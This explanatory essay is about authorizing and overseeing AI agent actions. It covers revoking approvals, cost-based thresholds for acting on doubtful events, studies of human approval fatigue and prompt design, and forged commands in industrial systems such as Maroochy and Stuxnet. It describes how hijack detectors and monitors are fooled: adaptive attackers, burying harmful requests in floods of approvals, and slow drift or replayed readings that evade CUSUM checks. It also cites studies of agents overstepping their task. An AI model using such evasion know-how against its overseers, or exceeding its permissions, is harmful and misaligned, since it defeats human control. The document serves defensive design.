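Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused some of the runs. The first column makes the models look worse than they are, since in 22 of the 36 cases without a signal their tools could not have revealed the change. In the other 14 they could have found it by rereading the data, but even GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in eight of those. A notice works well for the strongest models if it arrives in time. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice came in runs where it had already sent the change.

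Santos-Grueiro's remedy puts the final check in the service that makes the change permanent. The service confirms, in the same indivisible step as the change, that the approval still stands, that it covers this exact action, and that the facts behind it still hold. One approval must satisfy all these conditions. Suppose the manager approves Arctic Parts with its old account, approves it again with a new account, and then withdraws the second approval. If a program checks separately whether there is a live approval and whether the new account is the one on file, both checks will pass, even though the only live approval is for the old account.

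The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. Checking gets harder when one organization holds the approvals and another makes the change, as with the warehouse and its bank. In that case, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, which covers one exact action, works once and expires soon. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel the reservation. If a reservation lasts five minutes, a payment could still go out almost five minutes after the manager withdraws the approval, or slightly later if the two organizations' clocks disagree.

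A permission may also need to end when the evidence behind it changes, even if nobody has withdrawn it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, numbers the successive states of an agent's authority and calls them epochs. If a trading agent's limits shrink after a market shock, epoch 41 gives way to epoch 42, and any order approved in epoch 41 but still queued needs a new approval. Shajari tested this only in a simulated trading system. The warehouse could use the same idea. If a technician discovered that a probe was badly calibrated, any pending restart based on its readings would lapse.

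Stopping everything a long-running agent has started is harder than withdrawing one approval. The agent may have queued a payment, scheduled a weekly order and asked another company's agent to arrange a delivery. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that such actions may still go ahead after someone stops the program, cancels its task or revokes its token. A remote service may already have accepted the job and no longer check the token.

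In this design, the principal's system first retires the permission so nobody can issue new tokens or jobs under it. Each service that can act then sets up a fence that rejects anything depending on the retired permission, and reports what it had already accepted. The system also accounts for messages in transit, because two services can both report an empty queue while a job is on its way from one to the other. Work that another principal has independently authorized may continue, but only under that principal's permission.

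The result can be that the permission has ended, that it hasn't, or that the system can't tell. A timeout never counts as success. In scripted tests, runs that relied on cancellation alone still accepted an action scheduled earlier, while runs with a fence refused it. All 17 test cases came out as expected, but none involved a real outside service. A fence cannot recover money already sent.

Some services offer no fence, no way to ask what they have accepted, and no expiry. For these services, the answer will always be that the system can't tell. If the warehouse has to use one, it should hold back each order until shortly before the service needs it, because the warehouse can still cancel an order it hasn't sent.

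## What to do with a doubtful event

An event can still be in doubt after all these checks. Suppose the warehouse has an American branch with its own agent, which receives two odd notifications one night. One reports that the manager has approved a $40,000 payment, although the manager is normally asleep at that hour. The other reports that a freezer has warmed from −20 °C to −5 °C in a minute. The agent can act on a notification, ignore it, wait for corroboration, ask a person, or take a smaller step that it can reverse. The branch's table may allow action in both cases, but it doesn't specify how to treat an approval that may be false.

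### How sure the agent has to be

The right choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the event is genuine, F the loss from acting on a false event, and M the loss from ignoring a true one. Then:

expected loss from acting = (1 − p)F

expected loss from ignoring = pM

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the agent should act only when

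p > F / (F + M)

If the agent pays on a false approval, the branch loses $40,000. If it ignores a genuine one, the supplier charges a $200 late fee. The threshold is 40,000/40,200, or about 0.995, so the agent should refuse the payment even when the approval is 99% likely to be genuine. For the freezer, an unnecessary technician visit costs $150 and a load of spoiled fish costs $30,000. That threshold is 150/30,150, or about 0.005, so the agent should send a technician even if there is only a 1% chance that the alarm is real.

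*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about credit cards. In its example, a bank that approves a payment earns 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and costs $20 if it was legitimate, because refusals annoy customers. On these figures, the bank should approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least about 96% likely to be.

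Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If the freezer really has failed, the branch has to pay the $150 for the technician's visit anyway, so that money isn't the cost of a mistake. F and M should include only how much more a wrong decision costs than the right one.

### When asking is cheaper

Suppose that asking someone takes $5 worth of their time and that they always answer correctly. At p = 0.99, making the payment costs the branch $400 in expectation, ignoring the approval costs $198, and asking costs $5. More generally, if asking costs c, it beats ignoring when pM > c and beats acting when (1 − p)F > c. The single threshold becomes two, c/M and 1 − c/F:

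| Action | Ignore if p is below | Ask in between | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $40,000 | 2.5% | Yes | 99.99% |
| Send a technician | 0.02% | Yes | 96.7% |

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived two such thresholds for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked the user between the two, and opened the calendar above the higher one. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents, which should ask only when the expected improvement is worth the user's time and effort.

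The cost of asking varies. If waking the manager costs the equivalent of $50, the agent should send the technician without asking once p exceeds 67%. At $150, asking never makes sense, because sending the technician costs the same.

### Rare forgeries and false alarms

A detector that looks for forged notifications can help estimate p, but its alarms are easy to misread. Suppose that attackers forge one notification in 10,000, and that the detector catches 99% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine notifications. Out of a million notifications, the numbers are:

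| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | 99 | 1 |
| Genuine | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged notifications are forged, so about 1% of the detector's alarms are correct. People tend to expect something closer to 99% because they overlook how rare forgeries are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considers a site with a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from attacks. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every attack could flag no more than one harmless entry in 100,000. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore them all. Security experts had long known that the best time for a burglar to get around an alarm system is during the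 day, when false alarms have made the guards careless.

A forgery detector can be useful even if only 1% of the payments it flags are forged. Without the detector, the probability p that a payment is genuine is 0.9999 for every payment. Paying without asking then has an expected cost of $4, so it isn't worth spending $5 to ask. With the detector, p falls to about 0.99 for a flagged payment, and the agent should ask. An unflagged payment has about a one in a million chance of being forged, so the agent can pay. The expected cost per payment falls from $4 to about 9 cents. The same flag on a freezer alarm wouldn't change what the agent should do, because at p = 0.99 it should still send the technician.

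Detectors of hijacked AI agents have the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested programs that read the record of an agent's tool calls after each session. One detector had a high AUROC, 0.879, but if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. In the published evaluations that the paper examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, so alarms in those tests were far more likely to be right than they would be in use.

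### Attackers who change the odds

These calculations assume that the rate and appearance of forgeries stay the same. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when the rate changes, but only if genuine and forged examples each look as they did before. An attacker who learns what the detector flags can change both the rate and the appearance of forgeries. Suppose the detector now catches only 10% of forgeries, and this success encourages attackers to forge one notification in 100. The p of an unflagged payment drops from 0.999999 to 0.991, and the expected loss from paying rises from 4 cents to $364. The software will keep using the old figures until someone discovers the forgeries.

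Attackers can also choose when to spoof an event. Ozmen and colleagues, who studied spoofed smart-home events, assume that attackers can wait as long as they like and can recognize events from network traffic even if it is encrypted. A detector's success against events spoofed at random times is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do against such attackers. Abbasi and colleagues found that only one of the eleven evaluations they examined had tested attackers who adapt, and their own tests included none. Even without adaptive attackers, none of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another.

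The branch can still use estimated probabilities for ordinary faults, such as drifting probes. For actions an attacker could profit from, it is safer to follow a fixed rule, such as always calling the supplier before the first payment into a new account. The threshold for sending a technician is so low that almost any forged alarm will lead to a visit, so the branch needs a limit on visits more than a better detector.

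### Waiting and doing less

Waiting makes sense when the information gained is worth more than the harm from the delay. A full freezer takes hours to thaw, so the agent can spend ten minutes collecting more readings to find out whether the −5 °C was a glitch, but waiting until morning could ruin the stock. For the payment, waiting until the manager wakes up costs at most the $200 late fee. Each wait needs a deadline and a default action if no corroboration comes by then. The agent would call the technician about the freezer and withhold the payment.

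When attackers are rare, acting on every security alarm is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* therefore proposes response policies based on waiting times.

While the agent waits, the software can quarantine the notification, so that people can read it but it cannot start any action. The software should store the original message with the reason for the doubt, and confirm receipt so that the sender stops retrying. Before releasing the notification, it should repeat the checks, because the manager may since have withdrawn the approval. One person should be responsible for emptying the quarantine, because if nobody reads it, the branch is in effect ignoring everything in it.

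A rate limit of n actions a day caps the cost of false events at nF a day, whatever the value of p. With a limit of one technician's visit a day, that is $150. But an attacker can use up the limit with a false alarm in the morning, and a real failure in the afternoon then gets no visit. So the branch should set a separate limit for each freezer and send any alarm above the limit to a person.

Horvitz recommends that a system respond to uncertainty by "doing less", provided it does that correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. Shajari similarly suggests limiting a trading agent in doubtful market conditions to smaller positions, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. The branch's agent could prepare the payment without sending it, or ask the technician to keep an hour free.

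Agents don't reliably recognize when to hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks, generated and checked by software. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, which contains a single change, such as conflicting records or a broken tool. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Newer models may do better, but skill at ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining.

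When a user asked them to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, some agents cancelled first and then found that no suitable seat was available. Ordinary code could prevent this mistake by requiring the agent to complete certain checks before its first irreversible step.

### Missing, late and flooding notifications

If a freezer probe reports only temperatures above −10 °C, its silence may mean that the freezer is cold, that a message was lost, or that someone suppressed it. Ozmen and colleagues give the example of an attacker who masks a fire alarm's notification, so a rule meant to unlock the door in a fire never runs. If a probe reports every minute, even when nothing is wrong, silence suggests a problem, and the software can treat ten minutes without a reading as a trigger.

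Freezer probes are easy to silence, for instance by unplugging a router, so silence should trigger only actions that the branch could tolerate if a stranger caused them, such as asking someone to look at the freezer. If all the probes go silent at once, the network has probably failed, but someone should still go and look, because a power cut would also silence the probes and would stop the compressors too. If each reading carries a signature and a sequence number, an attacker cannot fill the gap with invented or old readings.

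The agent also needs a rule for when it asks a question and gets no answer. If it writes "I will pay at five unless you object", it treats an unread message as approval, and an attacker can get the payment by blocking the user's reply. Claude Code is more cautious. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, in unattended runs it denies any tool call that needs approval unless a rule or a hook (a small program the user has set up) approves it. Similarly, LookOut withdrew with an apology if the user didn't respond.

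If a freezer fails and the manager doesn't answer, the stock could spoil if the agent withdraws. The manager can instead give a standing instruction in advance, such as "If nobody answers within 15 minutes, call the technician," so that the agent has the manager's permission to act and doesn't have to treat silence as permission.

A late notification can be accurate but out of date. If a warning that a freezer was warm at 3 a.m. arrives at 9 a.m., the freezer may be cold again, so the agent should read the current temperature before it calls anyone. But if the payment provider reports a day late that a customer has paid, the agent can still mark the invoice as settled.

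Too many notifications can wear out the people who answer them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. A larger number of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received every request than when they received only a selection, and an attacker could bury one harmful request under many harmless ones. These results depend on Turan's assumptions about fatigue and don't show how quickly real people tire. The branch can reduce the load by combining forty alarms from one freezer into one question. It can also limit each source separately, so that a flood of emails doesn't hold up a freezer alarm.

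### How well people answer

Unlike the person assumed in the $5 question, who always answers correctly, real people get tired and distracted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

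Real users may be more careful than the testers, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no code of their own to lose. In ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern safe commands, so this figure alone is little evidence of how careful they are. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge, though they may often do so for reasons other than safety.

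The automated check couldn't replace the branch's bookkeeper. It can detect a command that would delete a database, but it can't verify from a payment order that a supplier really changed banks. It also falls back on manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so people must still handle some of the hardest cases.

Other research suggests why people approve too much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example naming a script without showing what it would do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in long records of an agent's steps.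 In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent, and many were highly confident even though they had missed defects in its work.

Repeated approval is weak evidence that an action is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that the approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust. The branch's managers shouldn't change "ask" to "allow" just because the staff always say yes.

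### Prompts that help

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of approval prompt. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then copies the raw invoice rows into a file and requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can detect the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier steps.

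Eighty volunteers, 20 for each kind of prompt, made 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The first prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's instructions and a full log. The fourth added only a sentence connecting those facts, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

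These error rates can replace the assumption that the person always answers correctly. If the person approves a share a of false events and refuses a share r of genuine ones, asking costs c + (1 − p)aF + prM. The last column applies this formula to the $40,000 payment at p = 0.99:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | $242 |
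| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | $198 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | $160 |
| Same facts with a connecting sentence | 24.2% | 14.2% | $130 |

If the bookkeeper missed false approvals as often as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands, asking with the most basic prompt would cost at least $351. That is worse than ignoring the approval without asking, which would cost $198.

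The connecting sentence may not have caused the last improvement. After adjustment, unsafe approvals differed by 7.9 percentage points between the last two prompts, but the plausible range ran from almost 20 points in favor of the sentence to about 4 points against it. The evidence is stronger for showing people the original instructions and what the agent has done. The median decision took 39 seconds with the log, compared with 16 seconds with the short description. Participants were also probably more alert than a bookkeeper who sees one forgery a year, because on average half the requests they saw were bad.

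Prompting people less often doesn't necessarily make them check more carefully. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. People in this group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided every action.

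The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the group with rules never saw the excessive actions that its "never" rules had blocked, and Yan assigned some later participants to that group without randomizing. But even counting those blocks, the group with rules stopped fewer excessive actions overall. The warehouse's table has many "ask" entries, and each only postpones the decision. Where the managers already know the answer should be no, they should write "forbid".

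*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes existing products that ask less often by putting related actions into one question, asking for approval of a whole plan, or letting the agent work freely in a closed environment and asking only before acting outside it. The branch could put the night's routine payments into one question but should ask separately about any payment to a new account, since a forged one would be easy to miss in a list of thirty.

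*Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing in the prompt whether an action can be undone. For the doubtful approval, the prompt could show the bookkeeper the amount, the account and a warning that the bank may not return the money. It could also require the bookkeeper to enter when the manager confirmed the payment by phone, on the number already on file, instead of offering an "approve" button. A tired bookkeeper could still invent a time, but couldn't approve the payment with one absent-minded click.

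## Forged commands and readings in industrial control

The warehouse's table allows the agent to restart a compressor once when two kinds of instrument both indicate that it has failed. The agent's software enforces that limit, but the compressor's controller may not. Many industrial controllers carry out any well-formed command they receive, whoever sent it. A stranger on the warehouse's network could therefore restart the compressor fifty times without going through the agent. Utilities and factories have dealt with forged messages like these since at least 2000.

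### Loops, readings and commands

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-82, describes a plant as a collection of control loops. In each loop, a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which compares it with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve or a motor. The actuator changes the process, and the sensor measures the result. In a freezer, the probe is the sensor, the thermostat is the controller and the compressor is the actuator.

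A utility with many sites adds a central computer that runs a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. The computer collects readings from each site, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, displays them to the operators, and sends out new set points. An attacker can forge either the readings or the commands. A forged command operates the actuator directly, while a forged reading leads the controller or an operator to take the action the attacker wants, or to do nothing when they should act.

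A device using Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common, can act on a command without checking who sent it. On a serial cable, the message that switches on an output is eight bytes long and contains only the device's address, a number for the function "write one output", the number of the output, the code for "on", and a checksum. The device recalculates the checksum and switches on the output if the two match. The checksum detects errors caused by electrical noise on the cable but, like an ordinary hash, is no evidence of who sent the message. Control Design's *Beyond the air gap* notes that Modbus has no encryption or authentication of its own.

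Modbus, a pure example of the command view of authority, treats every message as an order. That was reasonable when the cable ran through a locked building, because only people with a key could send anything. Stouffer and colleagues explain that industrial systems used to be isolated and ran on specialized hardware, but have since moved to ordinary computers, standard networks and wireless links. Locking the building therefore no longer limits who can send messages, but Modbus still obeys them all.

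### Sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire

In early 2000, the new sewage control system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps didn't run when they should have, alarms didn't reach the central computer, and the computer lost contact with some of the 142 pumping stations it controlled by radio. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, reconstructs the case largely from court records. Vitek Boden had supervised the system's installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned, applied to the council for a job and didn't get it. He then drove around the area on at least 46 occasions with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's pump-station computers, sending commands to the stations. About 800,000 liters of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

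The stations and the central computer accepted any message that arrived on the right frequency, in the right format, with a valid station number. A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager noticed that the corrupt messages seemed to come from station 14. He went there, found the station working properly, and changed its number to 3, so any further message from number 14 had to be forged. This revealed that there was an intruder, and Yager briefly blocked the false messages. But the intruder switched to number 1 and, on the last night, to number 4. Changing a station's number couldn't prevent further forgeries because station numbers aren't secret.

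The lack of authentication also made the attack hard to detect. The council and the contractor first suspected installation faults and reinstalled the software. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the system kept no log until the contractor added one in February, and its engineers confirmed human interference only on March 16. The largest spill came ten days later. The faults didn't return to their normal level until October, almost six months after Boden's arrest.

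At the trial, Boden argued that a malfunction might have produced three identical messages in the log, sent on one day from the numbers 000, 099 and 004. The engineers replied that maintenance staff had sent the first two while trying to repair the damage. The court convicted Boden and sentenced him to two years in prison. If each device had signed its messages with its own key, investigators could have used the log to tell which device sent each one.

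### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Stuxnet was malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's centrifuges broke often, so a protection system isolated faulty ones and released excess gas pressure. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analyzes an early version of Stuxnet that took over the controllers of this system. A single controller could serve 984 centrifuges.

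The malicious code placed itself between the controller's normal program and its inputs and outputs. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then played them back in a loop, so the operators' screens and any alarm software received data showing normal operation. The normal program kept running, but its inputs were false and its outputs no longer had any effect. Meanwhile the malicious code closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but couldn't leave, and the pressure rose. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that it also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the relief valves stayed shut.

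The operators had, in effect, a standing instruction to let the plant run as long as the readings looked normal. The recording met that condition, so nobody had to forge an order to them.

Stuxnet's better-known attack, on the speed of the centrifuges, played nothing back. Many accounts connect the recording with this attack, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about the software. This later version suspended the normal program while it drove the rotors from 63,000 up to 84,600 revolutions per minute, and on another occasion down to 120. The controller's memory kept the last speeds from before the attack, and any screen that read the memory would have shown them. A stale value can hide an attack as well as a recording can, at least for something that normally stays constant.

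It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner notes that outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

### Sirens in Dallas and trains in Taiwan

In April 2017, someone set off all 156 of Dallas's emergency sirens when there was no emergency. CBS News' *Lack Of Encryption Blamed For False Dallas Emergency Sirens* (2017) reports that the person did this by broadcasting a few tones over the radio. The sirens responded to the right sequence of tones regardless of who sent it. Security Sales & Integration's *Dallas Emergency Siren Hack Resulted From Lack of Encryption* adds that the city had not set the system to use an encrypted signal.

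Dallas turned on encryption afterwards. Encryption makes it harder to compose a valid signal, but it doesn't stop someone from replaying a recorded one unless each signal contains something new, such as a counter.

A 2026 case shows that having security features isn't enough either. At 11:23 p.m. on April 5, a 23-year-old student sent a false General Alarm, the highest-priority signal, over the radio system of Taiwan's high-speed railway. The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* reports that the disruption lasted 48 minutes and that the railway hadn't changed its cryptographic keys in 19 years. According to the police account in heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system*, the student used a radio receiver connected to a laptop to listen to the railway's traffic, worked out its settings and programmed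 them into a handheld radio. A friend had reportedly supplied some of the settings.

The reports differ on details. ThaiCERT's *Taiwanese Student Disrupts High-Speed Rail System, Exposing Security Weaknesses in Critical Infrastructure* reports three stopped trains, not four. According to heise online, the trains automatically received the instruction to brake, whereas CPO Magazine says station staff received the alarm and told the trains to brake. The staff later counted their radios and found none missing, so the alarm must have come from a radio that wasn't theirs.

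If the staff did make that decision, it was the right one, because a needless stop does far less harm than an ignored emergency. The railway therefore has to solve the problem by making the alarm harder to forge, not by training people to be more skeptical.

### Checks on commands and readings

DNP3, a protocol that many electricity and water utilities use, has an optional extension called Secure Authentication. In its basic form, a command works like this:

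1. The control center sends a command, such as "start pump 2".
2. The station doesn't carry it out yet. It replies with a challenge, which contains a random number and a sequence number.
3. The control center computes a keyed hash over the challenge and the command, using a session key that both sides hold, and sends back the result.
4. The station does the same calculation and starts the pump only if the results match.

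The hash is the kind that protects webhooks, but the random number replaces the timestamp. An attacker can't reuse a recorded answer because the next challenge will be different, and the station doesn't need an accurate clock. However, each command requires an extra exchange of messages. A faster mode avoids this by attaching the hash to the command itself and relying on an earlier challenge and a rising sequence number.

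The extension would have stopped someone who had only a radio and knew the station numbers. But Boden had a genuine pump-station computer, and if it had contained a valid key, his commands would have been accepted until somebody canceled that key. The extension would not have stopped Stuxnet either, because Stuxnet was already inside the controller. Utilities may also apply the check only to critical commands, which leaves ordinary readings open to forgery.

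A much older feature of DNP3, select-before-operate, protects against errors but not against forged commands. The control center selects an output, the station repeats the selection back, and the control center then sends a command to operate it. The station acts only if that command arrives within a short time and matches the selection. This catches garbled messages, and it can catch an operator who has picked the wrong breaker, but a forger can send both messages as easily as one. Many devices also accept a "direct operate" command that skips the selection.

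Some protocols can also label the quality of a reading. In DNP3, a value can come with flags that mark it as online, out of range, forced by hand, or left over from before the station lost contact with the sensor. Plain Modbus has no standard place for such flags, so a register that contains 0 may mean 0 °C or that the probe has never reported anything. Flags help identify accidental faults, but the device that sends the reading also sets the flag, so a forger will mark a false reading as good.

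When a plant can't verify who sent a message, it can restrict who is able to send one. The international standards series IEC 62443 has operators group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control every connection, or conduit, between them. Stouffer and colleagues recommend several layers of network, with the most critical communications in the most secure layer. They also recommend a buffer network between the offices and the plant, so that no traffic passes directly between them. In some places they suggest a one-way gateway, which lets readings out but physically prevents commands from getting in.

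Zones do not stop an attacker who is already inside one. Boden's radio reached the pumping stations without passing through any firewall. Langner thinks Stuxnet's early version probably arrived on an engineer's portable computer or a USB stick. He sees the later enthusiasm for isolated networks as a sign that people had not understood the attack.

### Why old protocols stay in use

DNP3, Modbus and other protocols have authenticated versions, some dating from the early 2000s, but few operators use them. The US infrastructure security agency CISA interviewed operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food industries and published the results in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarizes the operators' reasons for not using the authenticated versions.

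Cost is the first obstacle to secure communication. Upgrading a component to support it can cost as much as the component did, and sometimes there is also a license fee. Operators found it easier to justify spending on network zones and monitoring. Many also thought that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make their own networks harder to monitor. Signing messages without encrypting them prevents forgery and leaves them readable. CISA advises operators to sign broadly and encrypt only where the data are sensitive.

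Some protection messages in electrical substations have to arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators worried that older devices couldn't compute signatures that fast. They also worried that an expired certificate, the file that links a key to a device, could cause a device to discard a critical safety message. In many plants, one team manages the devices and another the certificates, so a certificate might expire unnoticed. Buying guidance hosted by the FBI's IC3 calls for products that "fail loudly" when a certificate expires but still allow critical processes. Continuing with a warning seems right for a freezer alarm but wrong for a payment.

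All of this is slower because operators keep industrial equipment for decades. Langner estimates that they take around ten years to adopt a new technology because they wait until others have proved it. A common compromise is to keep the old devices and put a gateway in front of them that accepts only authenticated traffic, but the gateway doesn't protect the cable behind it. After attackers took over industrial devices in Poland's power grid, CISA again warned that many operators use protocols without basic authentication, as ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack* reports.

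### Predicting what the probe should read

A different kind of defense ignores who sent a reading and asks whether it is physically plausible. Software predicts the next reading from a model of the process and compares the two. The difference is the residual, r. One large residual may be a glitch, so the software adds them up over time:

r = reported temperature − predicted temperature

S = max(0, previous S + |r| − b)

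The allowance b is a little larger than the usual prediction error, so S stays near zero in normal operation. If the errors stay larger than b, S grows, and the software raises an alarm when S passes a limit. Engineers call this method a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

Suppose a warehouse freezer stands in a room at 20 °C. Its thermostat starts the compressor at −19 °C and stops it at −21 °C. If y is the last reported temperature and u is the share of the past ten minutes in which the compressor ran, a simple model is

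predicted temperature = y + 0.01(20 − y) − 0.8u

The second term is the heat that leaks in and the third is the cooling. At −20 °C, the freezer warms by 0.4 °C in ten minutes with the compressor off and cools by 0.4 °C with it on. Let b be 0.2 and the limit 1.0. The compressor is off, and after 10:20 an attacker holds the reported temperature at −20.0 °C so that the thermostat never starts it again:

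| Time | Real temperature | Reported | Predicted | Size of r | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | −20.3 | −20.3 | −20.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10:20 | −20.0 | −20.0 | −19.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10:30 | −19.6 | −20.0 | −19.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10:40 | −19.2 | −20.0 | −19.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10:50 | −18.8 | −20.0 | −19.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 11:00 | −18.4 | −20.0 | −19.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 11:10 | −18.0 | −20.0 | −19.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
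| 11:20 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −19.6 | 0.4 | 1.2, alarm |

The alarm comes an hour after the forgery begins, while the stock is still solidly frozen. No single reading looks wrong, because −20 °C is what the freezer should show.

### Staying under the limit

An attacker who knows b can avoid the alarm by lying more slowly. Suppose every reported temperature is 0.2 °C colder than the prediction. Then |r| − b is zero, and S never rises. The thermostat still keeps the reported temperature around −20 °C, but it runs the compressor too little, and the real temperature drifts upward. If d is the gap between the real temperature and the reported one, then every ten minutes

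new d = 0.99d + 0.2

The gap between the actual and displayed temperatures is 1.2 °C after an hour, 5.2 °C after five hours and 10 °C after eleven and a half hours. An attacker who starts in the evening could warm the freezer to about −10 °C by morning while the screen still shows −20 °C.

The model does limit what the attacker can achieve. Heat leaks in more slowly as the freezer gets warmer, so a constant lie of size r can never produce a gap larger than r/0.01. That limit is 20 °C when r is 0.2 °C, which is too high to be useful, but only 5 °C when r is 0.05 °C. The warehouse could reduce the possible damage by lowering b to 0.05. But the model's ordinary errors are about 0.1 °C, so S would grow by 0.05 at each reading and cause a false alarm every three and a half hours. A better model or probe would allow a lower b.

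The sign of the residuals also helps, because ordinary errors fall on both sides of zero and roughly cancel out overnight, while this attacker's are always negative. A second check on their average would catch the drift, and the attacker would have to shift the false readings even more slowly to avoid it.

### A secret change that exposes a recording

Replayed readings can defeat the model completely. Suppose an attacker closes a valve so that the compressor runs without cooling, and then replays yesterday's temperatures. When the recording rises to −19 °C, the thermostat starts the compressor, and the recording then falls, as the real temperature did yesterday. Because the controller's commands match the recording, the residuals look normal while the freezer thaws.

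To expose a replayed recording, the software can make small changes to the control input that an attacker can't predict. For example, it might delay a randomly chosen compressor start by twenty minutes. The real temperature would keep rising by about 0.4 °C every ten minutes, but the recording would show it falling by 0.4 °C because the compressor started on time yesterday. The residual would be about 0.8 °C twice in a row, S would go from 0 to 0.6 and then to 1.2, and the alarm would sound. The test occasionally lets the freezer get 0.8 °C warmer than usual, but it doesn't wear out the motor with extra starts. Such tests may do more harm in a chemical plant, where even small variations can spoil a product.

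This works against a recording, but an attacker who can see when the compressor runs and has a good model of the freezer can calculate a convincing temperature for every delay. Stuxnet's code had access to the controller's inputs and outputs, so a more elaborate version could have done the same. The check is therefore better run on a separate device with its own connection to the probe and the power meter. A simpler check for repetition might have detected Stuxnet's 21-second loop, because the noise in real readings hardly ever repeats exactly.

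### What carries over to AI agents

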